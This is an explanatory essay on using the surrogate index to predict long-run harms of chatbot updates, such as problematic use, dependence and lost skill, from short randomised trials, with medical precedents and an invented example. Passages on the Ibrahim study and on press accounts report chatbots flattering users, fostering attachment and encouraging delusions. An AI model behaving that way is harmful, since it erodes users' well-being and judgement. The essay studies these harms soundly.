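# Predicting the long-run harms of AI systems from short evaluations with the surrogate index

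## Why harms outlast the evaluation, and how other fields have handled delay

The surrogate index is a statistical method that predicts the long-run effect of a treatment from its short-run effects. A treatment is anything done to one group of people and not to another, such as a drug, a training course or a new version of a chatbot. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, built the method for cases such as job training, where a government wants to know how a programme affects employment over nine years but has to decide about it much sooner. Some harms of AI systems may take a year to show, while the people who decide on a release have weeks. Economists and online platforms already use the method, but its use on AI harms is a proposal that has had very little direct testing.

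### Short tests and slow harms

AI developers usually decide whether to release a model after days or weeks of testing, and replace it within months. Online platforms in general work on this timescale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who said a typical experiment lasts three days to three months. It also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The workshop experts agreed that their companies care about results over a quarter or a year, and that a typical experiment cannot run that long.

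Academic studies of chatbot users run slightly longer. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled studies, the longest of which lasted twelve weeks. It warns that such studies may miss effects such as emotional dependence, loss of skill in people who rely on AI to think for them, slow shifts in belief, and addictive use.

Part of the difficulty is that a slow harm can arise without a single bad output. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply can be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing to object to. Over many sessions, however, the replies may make it harder for the person to consider any other view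 of the quarrel. The example is an illustration, not evidence that this happens.

There is little evidence on what happens after a year, and most of it is observational, meaning that researchers recorded what people chose to do without assigning them to do it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and those who kept chatting may have been people who were already drifting away from their friends.

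*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites evidence on lost skill from a working paper by Strömberg and others, which used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. The working paper estimates that taking up AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their scores in closed-book exams. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a much-discussed study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics have pointed out that the study covered only nineteen doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate.

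There is also randomised evidence, but it covers only minutes of use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people who worked on mathematics or reading tasks. Ten to fifteen minutes with an AI assistant made people do worse and give up sooner once they no longer had it. A regulator or a parent would care about whether that drop lasts, which is a separate question.

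The early effect may even be the opposite of the late one. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews research indicating that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness for a while, but that continued use could deepen the disconnection that drove people to it. A team that measured loneliness for four weeks might therefore see an improvement and release a companion that harms its users later.

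There is also a hint that the length of exposure counts for more than the daily dose. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers had some participants stop using ChatGPT. Loneliness fell further among those with older accounts, whereas the time they had been spending on AI each day made no detectable difference. (Nobody randomised the age of the accounts, so early adopters may simply be different people.)

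This shows why finding no harm at four weeks is weak evidence about month twelve, though it doesn't settle how much harm chatbots do. Waiting out the year doesn't help much either, because the developer may well have retired the model by then.

### The terms, with an invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to release an update that gives its chatbot a warmer tone and a longer memory. It can test the update on users for four weeks. The company is worried about problematic use, in which users cannot cut down, neglect other things, and feel bad without the chatbot. A questionnaire scores this from 0 (no problem) to 100 (severe), and the company wants to know how the update would affect that score twelve months after people start using it.

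The company runs a *randomised experiment*, which online firms usually call an A/B test. A computer assigns each participant at random, with equal odds, to get the update or stay on the old version. Because only chance decides who gets the update, the two groups are alike on average in age, loneliness, how much they chatted before, and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the update is the cause. An observational study can't rule out other causes in this way, however many people it follows.

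An *outcome* is anything measured about a person after the treatment begins. Minutes of use per day in week four are a short-run outcome, and the problematic-use score at twelve months is the long-run outcome.

For any one person there are two possible outcomes, one with the update and one without. Call them Y(1) and Y(0). Nobody ever sees both, because the person gets only one version. The *average treatment effect* is the average of the difference over everyone in the population of interest:

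τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for "the average of". In a randomised experiment the estimate is simple, since each group can stand in for what would have happened to the other. Suppose that in week four the people with the update spend 34 minutes a day with the chatbot and the others 30. The estimated effect on daily use is then +4 minutes. An average of this kind can hide a good deal. Four minutes may mean that everybody chats slightly more, or that one user in thirty has added two hours.

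The company can compute that number at the end of week four, but it has to wait the full twelve months to compute the corresponding number for the twelve-month score. A *surrogate* is a short-run outcome used in place of the long-run one, and daily minutes are an obvious candidate.

To use minutes in this way, the company needs to estimate how many points higher the later score tends to be for each extra minute now. Suppose it has records of earlier users' daily minutes in the fourth week and their scores a year later. A linear regression finds the straight line that best fits those records, and the *regression coefficient* is the slope of the line. A coefficient of 0.1 means that earlier users who spent ten more minutes a day scored one point higher a year later, on average.

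That sentence describes a correlation in the records. It doesn't show that increasing someone's minutes by ten would add a point to the score. Lonely people may both chat more and run into trouble more, in which case the minutes are partly a sign of loneliness and cause less of the harm than the correlation suggests. Medicine faced this gap between predicting an outcome and changing it long before software companies did.

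### What medicine learned

Doctors have long judged treatments by markers they can measure early. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), an essay by Michael Lauer, deputy director at the US National Institutes of Health, lists blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour size as examples. Such markers are attractive because a trial that measures tumours needs fewer patients and less time than one that counts deaths, which takes many patients and many years.

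Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard for surrogates than a close relationship with the outcome, which had previously been enough. Under this standard, a measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on that measure is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. This requires the measure to capture whatever the treatment does to the outcome. For example, if one of two cancer drugs is toxic enough to kill some patients, using tumour shrinkage to compare the drugs' effects on survival can mislead, because the toxicity affects survival in a way that doesn't involve the tumour.

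Prentice also noted that whether a measure is a surrogate depends on which treatments are being compared. A series of blood-pressure readings might work for comparing two drugs for high blood pressure, he wrote, but is unlikely to work for comparing two drugs that lower cholesterol. So no measure is a good surrogate for heart disease in general. Similarly, a measure that worked for one chatbot update has to be validated again for the next.

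Cardiologists learned the same lesson from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in August 1989, four months after Prentice's paper appeared. People who survive a heart attack and then have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths and, as Lauer recalls, wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many doctors were so sure the drugs worked that they thought a trial against placebo would be unethical.

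The trial tested the surrogate under favourable conditions, because everyone in the comparison had already improved on it. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and the investigators then randomised the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

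The extra beats did predict death. The mistake was to infer that drugs that removed the beats would also prevent deaths, because the drugs harmed patients in some way that a count of beats could not detect. The same could happen with AI. An update might reduce the minutes people spend with a chatbot but leave them unable to do without the conversations that remain, and a company that measured only minutes would record a success.

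Lauer does not conclude that surrogates are useless, and some evidence supports him. Many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do prevent strokes and heart attacks. But an improvement in the marker alone does not show whether a particular drug will prevent them.

### Many surrogates and a second dataset

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang circulated their method as a working paper in 2019, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2025. They kept Prentice's requirement but used many markers at once, such as test scores, attendance, early earnings and spells of employment, because a single marker will rarely capture everything a treatment does. Researchers with several short-run results had often set aside those that were not statistically significant and weighed the rest by judgement. The index instead weights each short-run outcome by how much it helps to predict the long-run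 one.

The information about prediction comes from a second dataset, and this is the other novelty. Athey and colleagues work with two groups of people, neither of which has the complete record:

| | Treatment | Short-run outcomes | Long-run outcome | Prior characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental sample | known | known | missing | known |
| Observational sample | missing | known | known | known |

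The experimental sample shows how the treatment affected short-run outcomes, and the observational sample shows what long-run outcomes tend to follow them. The surrogate index, which links the two, is the long-run outcome predicted for a person from their short-run outcomes and baseline characteristics.

In their example, a school authority runs an experiment with smaller classes and measures the effect on mathematics and reading scores, but it cares about whether pupils finish high school. It can use older records to regress graduation on the two scores. To predict the effect on graduation, it then multiplies the effect on each score by that score's coefficient and adds the two products. For the invented chatbot, which has a single surrogate, multiplying an effect of +4 minutes a day by 0.1 points per minute predicts a rise of 0.4 points in the problematic-use score at twelve months.

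The 0.4 estimate is reliable only if the update affects later trouble entirely through the measured short-run outcomes, and if the link between minutes and later trouble is the same for people in the trial as for people in the old records. Athey and colleagues concede that readers may doubt the first condition in any given application. To address this, they propose building a library of indices that have matched known long-run results, and they contribute one from a Californian job-training experiment.

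### Where the method stands for AI

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published study that uses a surrogate index to predict a long-run harm of an AI system. Sigerson and colleagues, whose standard problem is predicting six-month activity on a platform from seven days of data, only remark that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

The closest work predicts product measures rather than long-run harms. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written at Spotify, works out when a change in test scores computed without real users can predict a change in what users do. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) makes such predictions for an assistant at Meta, with engagement over seven days as the outcome.

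The statistical methods would need little change to apply to harms, but the data are harder to get. Developers have plenty of usage logs, but these don't include questionnaire scores from a year later. Mitchell and colleagues list datasets that follow users over long periods among the things their field still has to build.

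## Choosing the harm, the evaluation window and the short-run measures

Before a company can use the surrogate index, it has to decide which long-run harm to predict, how long to run the trial (the *evaluation window*) and what to measure during it. Better statistical analysis cannot make up for a poor choice of any of these.

### Defining the effect

The question of whether a warmer chatbot "causes problematic use" is too vague to answer with a number. The company in the invented example has to specify whose harm it wants to estimate, at what date, after how much exposure, and compared with what.

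Because an update can badly affect a minority of users without changing the average much, the company might look only at new users, teenagers, or people who were lonely beforehand. It might also replace the average score with the share of users who score above a threshold, say 60 out of 100. That share is the average of an outcome that is 1 for people above the threshold and 0 for everyone else, so the method works the same way. The company should measure time from the day each person first gets the update. Harm at six months and harm at twelve months are separate targets, and each needs its own coefficients.

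Exposure takes more care. Suppose everybody in the trial goes back to the old version after four weeks. Following them up at twelve months would then reveal the effect of a brief exposure:

E[Y(update for four weeks, then old version) − Y(old version throughout)]

A release would leave people with the update for the whole year, so the company really wants the effect of continued use:

E[Y(update for twelve months) − Y(old version throughout)]

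Repeated use of a chatbot can affect people quite differently from a single conversation, even over a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested chatbots that varied in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they joked, professed feelings and took an interest in the user as a new friend might. Among participants who talked to their chatbot every weekday for four weeks, those with a relationship-seeking version ended up keener to seek AI companionship in future than those with a relationship-avoiding one, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The difference a month later was only 1.3 points among participants who had a single conversation, which could easily be chance.

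The estimated harm also depends on what the update is compared with. The company compares it with the old version, because that is what people would otherwise use, whereas a regulator might want to compare it with no chatbot at all. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) could make only the company's kind of comparison, because all 981 participants were assigned to use ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The study divided them into nine groups by combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic they liked). Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused the fall. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other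 possible causes.

The comparison of voice with text depends on whether the analysis holds time spent constant. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and people with the expressive voice averaged 6.16. The main analysis holds daily minutes constant and finds that both voices led to less emotional dependence than text. However, the voice itself made people talk for longer, and people who talked for longer ended up more dependent (though nobody randomised how long they talked). A developer that releases the voice also gets the extra minutes, so its target should include them. Holding minutes constant also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, since someone who types for six minutes a day may be a different sort of person from someone who talks for six.

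### Which harms suit the method

The surrogate index needs a long-run outcome for each person, and enough people who suffer the harm to estimate with a regression what comes before it. For many of the slow harms that Mitchell and colleagues list, psychologists already have questionnaires validated on large groups of people, including recent ones for compulsive chatbot use and emotional attachment to chatbots. Skill is even easier to measure, because researchers can give people a test. Harm to people's beliefs is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which changes of mind count as harm.

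The harm should also build up gradually, so that some of it appears within the evaluation window. A user might be perfectly content until the company withdraws the chatbot, and then become distraught. Four weeks of data from before the withdrawal would look much the same whether or not that distress followed.

Some catastrophic harms are too rare to predict with a surrogate index. If one user in 10,000 has a severe breakdown each year, a year of records on 20,000 earlier users would contain about two cases, too few for a regression to learn the early signs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect press accounts of people whose chatbots encouraged their delusions. Families described weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal, which sometimes ended in hospital or jail. These harms build up gradually, but a regression would still have too few cases to learn from.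 A company could instead choose lost sleep, which is common, as the long-run harm, but it would then have to assess the risk of breakdowns by other means.

Harms to institutions are unsuitable outcomes for a surrogate index because they have no score for each person. If chatbots weaken schools or a public's shared stock of facts, questionnaires given to individuals won't measure the damage. Anderson and colleagues criticise developers for optimising measures taken user by user and leaving effects such as polarisation to be audited afterwards. A surrogate index built from individual outcomes would miss these effects too.

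Harms that spread between users are harder to spot, because each user still has a score. The definition of Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that what happens to a person depends only on the version that person gets. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, people who had to give up AI asked relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas. Those relatives and colleagues presumably had more company as a result, but nobody measured them. Similarly, if an update leads people to ring their friends less, some of those friends may be in the comparison group, and their loneliness would make the update look better than it is. A trial that gives the update to one user in a hundred also cannot show what happens once everybody's friends have it. Assigning whole schools or workplaces to one version would help, but the trial would need a great many of them, because each counts for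 little more than one observation.

### Liking and wanting

Besides daily minutes, a company could record how much people enjoy the chatbot. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the best evidence so far that enjoyment and attachment can move in opposite directions.

The researchers wanted to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking in fine steps, so they trained a *steering vector*. This is a fixed list of numbers that makes a language model more relationship-seeking when added to the numbers the model uses internally to represent text. They multiplied the vector by a strength λ and applied it to the open model Llama-3.1-70B. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A written instruction could have had a similar effect, but users can talk a model out of following it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, instructed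 models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The study had 3,534 participants, all British adults. Of these, 2,028 joined the four-week trial, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday, and 1,506 joined the trial with a single conversation. Within each trial, participants were randomly assigned one of five strengths, a topic (their emotional life or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants were not randomly assigned to the trials themselves, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within them.

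Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but people with a dependence can keep wanting what they no longer much like. The table shows gaps from the four-week trial between relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) and relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), averaged over the month, on 100-point scales.

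| Measure | Average gap | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (could be chance) | no clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |

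The engagement gap narrowed because engagement fell by 0.17 points per session for relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for relationship-avoiding ones as people warmed to them. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed about eleven sessions after the twentieth, or a little over two weeks after the trial ended. Nobody knows whether they would have continued, but engagement on the first day would have been a poor guide to engagement in month two, let alone month twelve.

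Sadness at parting, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose instead, mostly in the final week. Participants were about to lose their chatbot then, so some of the rise may be a reaction to the end of the study. A company should therefore not measure attachment only on the last day.

The trial found no discernible benefit to mental or social health after four weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The trial also found no harm on average, and a sceptic could reasonably say that missing a chatbot is not yet an injury. The trial can't settle this, because it didn't measure outcomes at one year. It also gives no evidence that wanting predicts later trouble better than liking does. But one rose while the other fell, so a single "engagement" score would blend opposite changes. If both are recorded separately,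 a regression on data from earlier users can estimate how much each helps to predict later harm.

The averages also hide differences between participants. Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each participant's answers and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. There was one additional person with this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Trends fitted to one person's weekly answers are noisy, so individuals are only roughly classified.

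Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer could increase attachment, but making an already warm model even warmer could reduce it, so a new version has to be compared with the one people actually have.

Another way to measure wanting is to ask people whom they would turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a question of this kind from the 28-day ChatGPT trial. The share of participants who said they would choose AI to talk about personal issues rose from 25.4% at the start to 31.9% at the end, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The preference for AI rose among people who had discussed personal topics (by 11.6 percentage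 points) or topics of their own choice (by 9.5), but hardly changed among those who had discussed impersonal topics.

The dependence questionnaire from the same trial gives a different ranking. With time spent held constant, Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among people assigned personal topics than among people who chose their own. A company that used only this questionnaire would have rated personal conversations as the safer design, but the preference question would not have supported that conclusion.

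### Testing people without the AI

When the harm is lost skill, the most natural short-run measure can have the wrong sign. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments on this problem. In the second, which had the cleanest design, participants took a short test of easy fractions and then worked on eleven harder problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had already been given the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

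People did better while they had the assistant, but after losing it they solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. In reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. The first experiment found a larger gap in fractions, 57% against 74%, but it screened out weak participants using scores on problems for which half the participants had AI help, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group. A company that scored only assisted work would have recorded a clear benefit. An experiment with two designs of tutoring chatbot supports the same conclusion.

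How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants said they had mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Still, the share of requests that ask for a finished answer may be a useful short-run measure, and a developer could easily calculate it from its logs.

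The obvious surrogate for unaided skill a year from now is unaided skill at week four. A short-run version of the long-run outcome is called an *autosurrogate*. It is usually a strong candidate, because people who score high on something in one month tend to score high later. In the ChatGPT trial, problematic use after one week strongly predicted problematic use after four. But predicting which people will score high is easier than predicting how an update will change their scores.

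Taking the AI away can reveal social effects too. The deactivation experiment blocked 36 AI services in the browsers of 306 ChatGPT users for two weeks, while 319 others went without for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference in how much people socialised grew over time. Two weeks after everybody could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then, people in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, an effect that had not appeared when the block ended. An evaluation that ended with the block would not have measured these later results.

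Dropout may explain some of the effect in these late results if the people who left differed between the groups. About 86% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the block, but only 74% of the one-day group did, and 442 of the original 625 people answered the final survey. Taking AI away from people who have relied on it for years is also a different treatment from giving a warmer version to people who already have a chatbot. A company could still use the idea by asking everyone in both groups of its trial to go without the chatbot for two days in week four and recording how they get on.

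### Measuring several channels

An update can lead to harm through several channels, and a measure of one channel may stay flat while another channel changes. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that was sycophantic (it affirmed whatever the user thought), neutral or challenging, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that sycophancy could do some harm.

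People who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. A company that tracked only that time would have missed the difference in satisfaction. The gap is small, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result deserves less trust than their main ones. In one of those, people's usual preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic version. This difference appeared early and persisted.

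What people report can also differ from what they do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about them, another used a survey they had filled in, and a third had a memory of the previous days' conversations. The groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had disclosed, but the number of disclosures the researchers counted in the transcripts grew faster with the version that had a memory. The deactivation experiment found the opposite mismatch. Two weeks after the block, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but among people who shared their ChatGPT records the difference was too small to detect.

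Kirk and colleagues tested whether participants would give up their own time for a chatbot. At the end of the study, people could stay on without pay to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did.

Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. So the behaviour did not simply confirm the questionnaire results.

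A good surrogate is a plausible step between the update and the harm, responds within the window, and helps predict the harm among earlier users. Its scores must also be able to rise and fall. In the 28-day trial, the average score for problematic use after a week of ChatGPT was 1.20 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants could hardly improve, and the average could hide a few who were getting worse. For the invented company, a sensible list might include minutes of use, enjoyment, sadness at stopping, whom people turn to with a problem, time and satisfaction with friends, and the problematic-use questionnaire.

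### Allowing for novelty

People often react to a change because it is new. Suppose the invented update adds 11 minutes of daily use in week one, then 7, 5 and 4 minutes in the next three weeks. At 0.1 points per minute, the first week predicts a rise of 1.1 points in problematic use at twelve months, the average over all four weeks predicts about 0.7, and the fourth week predicts 0.4. The prediction should use the fourth week because the coefficient came from earlier users' fourth week.

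Dropping the early weeks is the simplest remedy. It throws away data, and it may not go far enough, because the extra minutes are still falling when the trial ends. The alternative is to model the decline, for instance with a curve that levels off:

effect in week t = a + b·e^(−ct)

Here a is the effect that remains once the novelty has gone, b sets the size of the novelty effect, and c is the speed at which it fades. In the invented numbers, the excess over 3 minutes halves every week (8, 4, 2, 1), so a is 3 and the prediction drops to 0.3 points. That is the better figure if the earlier users had already settled into their habits by their fourth week. With real data, four noisy weekly averages are barely enough to estimate three unknowns, and the straight lines that Kirk and colleagues fitted to their twenty sessions never level off, so they give no estimate of a. A simpler option is to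 use two surrogates in the regression, the level in week four and the change since week two, provided the records on earlier users contain both.

Novelty can also put people off. On the first day of the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one. With the survey-based version the shortfall was 0.39 points, and it shrank by about 0.05 a day, so roughly half of it had gone by day five. A one-day test would have made personalisation look like a safeguard against over-reliance. (Memory can't explain the first-day reluctance in the group whose chatbot had one, since there was nothing yet to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the instructions that told both personalised versions how to tailor their replies.)

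No standard novelty period applies to every trial. People felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people using the sycophantic and neutral versions felt more understood, with a steeper rise for the sycophantic one. The trials used different models, topics, countries and questions, and any of these could explain the difference. A company therefore has to plot the gap between its own two groups week by week. If the gap is still changing at the end, the company has to either extend the trial or admit that its prediction depends on a guess about where the gap will settle.

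### Using the same instruments in both samples

A measure can enter the index only if it exists both in the trial and in the records of earlier users, and means the same thing in both. Even small differences in wording can change what is being measured. At the start of their study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot", but in the weekly surveys they asked about the particular chatbot each person had been using. They decided that these were different measures and left the starting answers out of their main analysis, though including them led to the same conclusion. In a surrogate index, such a mismatch would mean applying a coefficient estimated from answers to one question to answers to a different question.

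Taking the first measurement too late can cause the same problem. The 28-day trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so the score already included any early effect of the voice. A company that treated this score as a characteristic users had before the trial would subtract part of the effect it wanted to measure. Scores that software assigns to chat transcripts need similar care. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these scores only weakly approximate a person's state of mind, and a new version of the software may score the same conversation differently.

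Even a measure as simple as minutes of use may predict harm differently in a trial than among ordinary users. Fang and colleagues told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the average was 5.32 minutes. Most of these people were probably following the instruction more than acting on any wish to talk. Ordinary users can stop whenever they like, so an extra minute is a better sign that they want to talk, and a coefficient learned from them would not apply to people who are paid to keep talking. The invented company would do better to let its trial participants use the chatbot as they please. It should also start asking ordinary users its chosen questions now, because the few year-long follow-ups of AI users are unlikely to have included them.

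## The assumption that short-run outcomes carry the whole effect

The company's prediction that its update will add 0.4 points depends on three assumptions, which Athey and colleagues state formally. Randomising who gets the update satisfies one of them. The other two, which concern the surrogates, are much stronger, and the company can't test them with the data it has in week four.

### The three assumptions

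Let W be 1 for a participant who gets the update and 0 for one who keeps the old version. S is a person's surrogates in week four, X is their characteristics from before the trial (such as age and earlier loneliness), and Y is their twelve-month score. P is E for people in the experimental sample and O for the earlier users in the observational sample. ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

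*Unconfounded assignment* is the assumption that

W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E

Here S(1) and S(0) are the surrogates a person would have with and without the update. Among participants with the same prior characteristics, who gets the update must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomly assigning the update ensures this.

*Surrogacy* is the assumption that

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

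Suppose two participants have the same age and earlier loneliness, chat for 34 minutes a day in week four, and give the same answers to every questionnaire, but only one has the update. Under surrogacy, the company should expect the same twelve-month score from both, because knowing which version each one has wouldn't improve the prediction. This is Prentice's requirement with prior characteristics added.

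*Comparability* is the assumption that

P ⊥ Y | S, X

Comparability also requires that the company expect the same later score from a trial participant and an earlier user with the same surrogates and characteristics. This expectation would be wrong if, say, the earlier users were enthusiasts who tried every new gadget and had dropped the chatbot within the year. Athey and colleagues note that medical researchers had long relied on comparability without stating it whenever they applied a known link between a marker and a disease to a new trial.

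The assumptions also require enough overlap between the groups. At each value of the surrogates, the trial needs some people with the update and some without, and every combination of surrogates and characteristics in the trial must also occur among earlier users. The company can check this requirement, unlike the others. If the update leads a few people to chat for six hours a day and no earlier user did so, the records contain no information about what happens to such people.

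### Why the assumptions are enough

The surrogate index is the average long-run outcome among earlier users with given surrogates and characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O]

The company can estimate this from its records. To get from there to the effect of the update, it needs the law of iterated expectations, which is the rule that a group's average equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their size. (A school can find its pupils' average height by averaging each class and then weighting the classes by the number of pupils.) When everyone in the trial has the same odds of getting the update, the argument runs as follows:

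E[Y(1) | P = E]

= E[Y | W = 1, P = E], by random assignment

= E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1, P = E] | W = 1, P = E ], by iterated expectations

= E[ E[Y | S, X, P = E] | W = 1, P = E ], by surrogacy

= E[ μ(S, X) | W = 1, P = E ], by comparability

The company starts with the average score if everyone in the trial had the update, which it can't observe. Random assignment lets it look only at those who got the update. It then groups them by surrogates and characteristics. Surrogacy lets it ignore the version when calculating each group's expected score, and comparability lets it take that score from the old records. The last line contains only things the company has measured.

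The same steps work for the old version, and subtracting one result from the other gives

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, P = E] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, P = E]

The company predicts a score for each participant, averages the predictions in each group and takes the difference. With minutes as the only surrogate and a straight-line index, this comes to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points, as before. If the chance of getting the update depended on participants' prior characteristics, the company would first have to compare people with similar characteristics.

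Athey and colleagues point out that when surrogacy or comparability fails, the calculation still gives the update's effect on the index, which is a reasonable summary of the short-run changes. It no longer gives the effect on the twelve-month score.

### Effects that bypass the surrogates

Surrogacy can fail because of a *direct effect*, the part of a treatment's long-run effect that doesn't pass through the measured surrogates. The name is slightly misleading, because the effect may involve many intermediate steps that the company didn't measure.

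The longer memory in the invented update could have a direct effect on the twelve-month score. In week four the chatbot has little to remember. By month nine it has stored the user's secrets, quarrels and family history, and a user who gives it up has to start again with a listener who knows none of this. If this raises the twelve-month score by 1 point, the update's total effect is 1.4 points, but an index based on minutes still gives 0.4.

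Even an early reading of the outcome itself may miss much of the effect. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial of 2,139 adults with HIV that compared one drug, zidovudine, with three other regimens. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, in the blood at week 96, and the surrogate was the same count at week 20. Because the week-96 count was available for about 63% of patients, the researchers could estimate the effect with and without assuming that the week-20 count carried all of it. With the assumption, they estimated that the other regimens raised the count by 31 cells per cubic millimetre relative to zidovudine, about half the estimate without it. A plausible explanation is that the better regimens went on protecting patients after week 20. The assumption also cut the standard error,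 a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, from 9.2 to 3.9, so the estimate looked more precise even though it was probably far too low.

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error that a failure of surrogacy causes. In a trial with equal odds, and if comparability holds, it simplifies to

true effect − predicted effect = E[gap × 4r(1 − r)]

The gap is the difference in expected long-run outcome between people with the update and people without it who have the same surrogates and characteristics. The letter r is the chance that a participant with those surrogates and characteristics has the update. If the update barely changes the surrogates, r is close to one half for everyone, 4r(1 − r) is close to 1, and the error includes nearly the whole gap. Failures of comparability, by contrast, add little error when the surrogates barely change. A company testing a modest update should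 therefore worry more about channels it hasn't measured than about small differences between its two samples.

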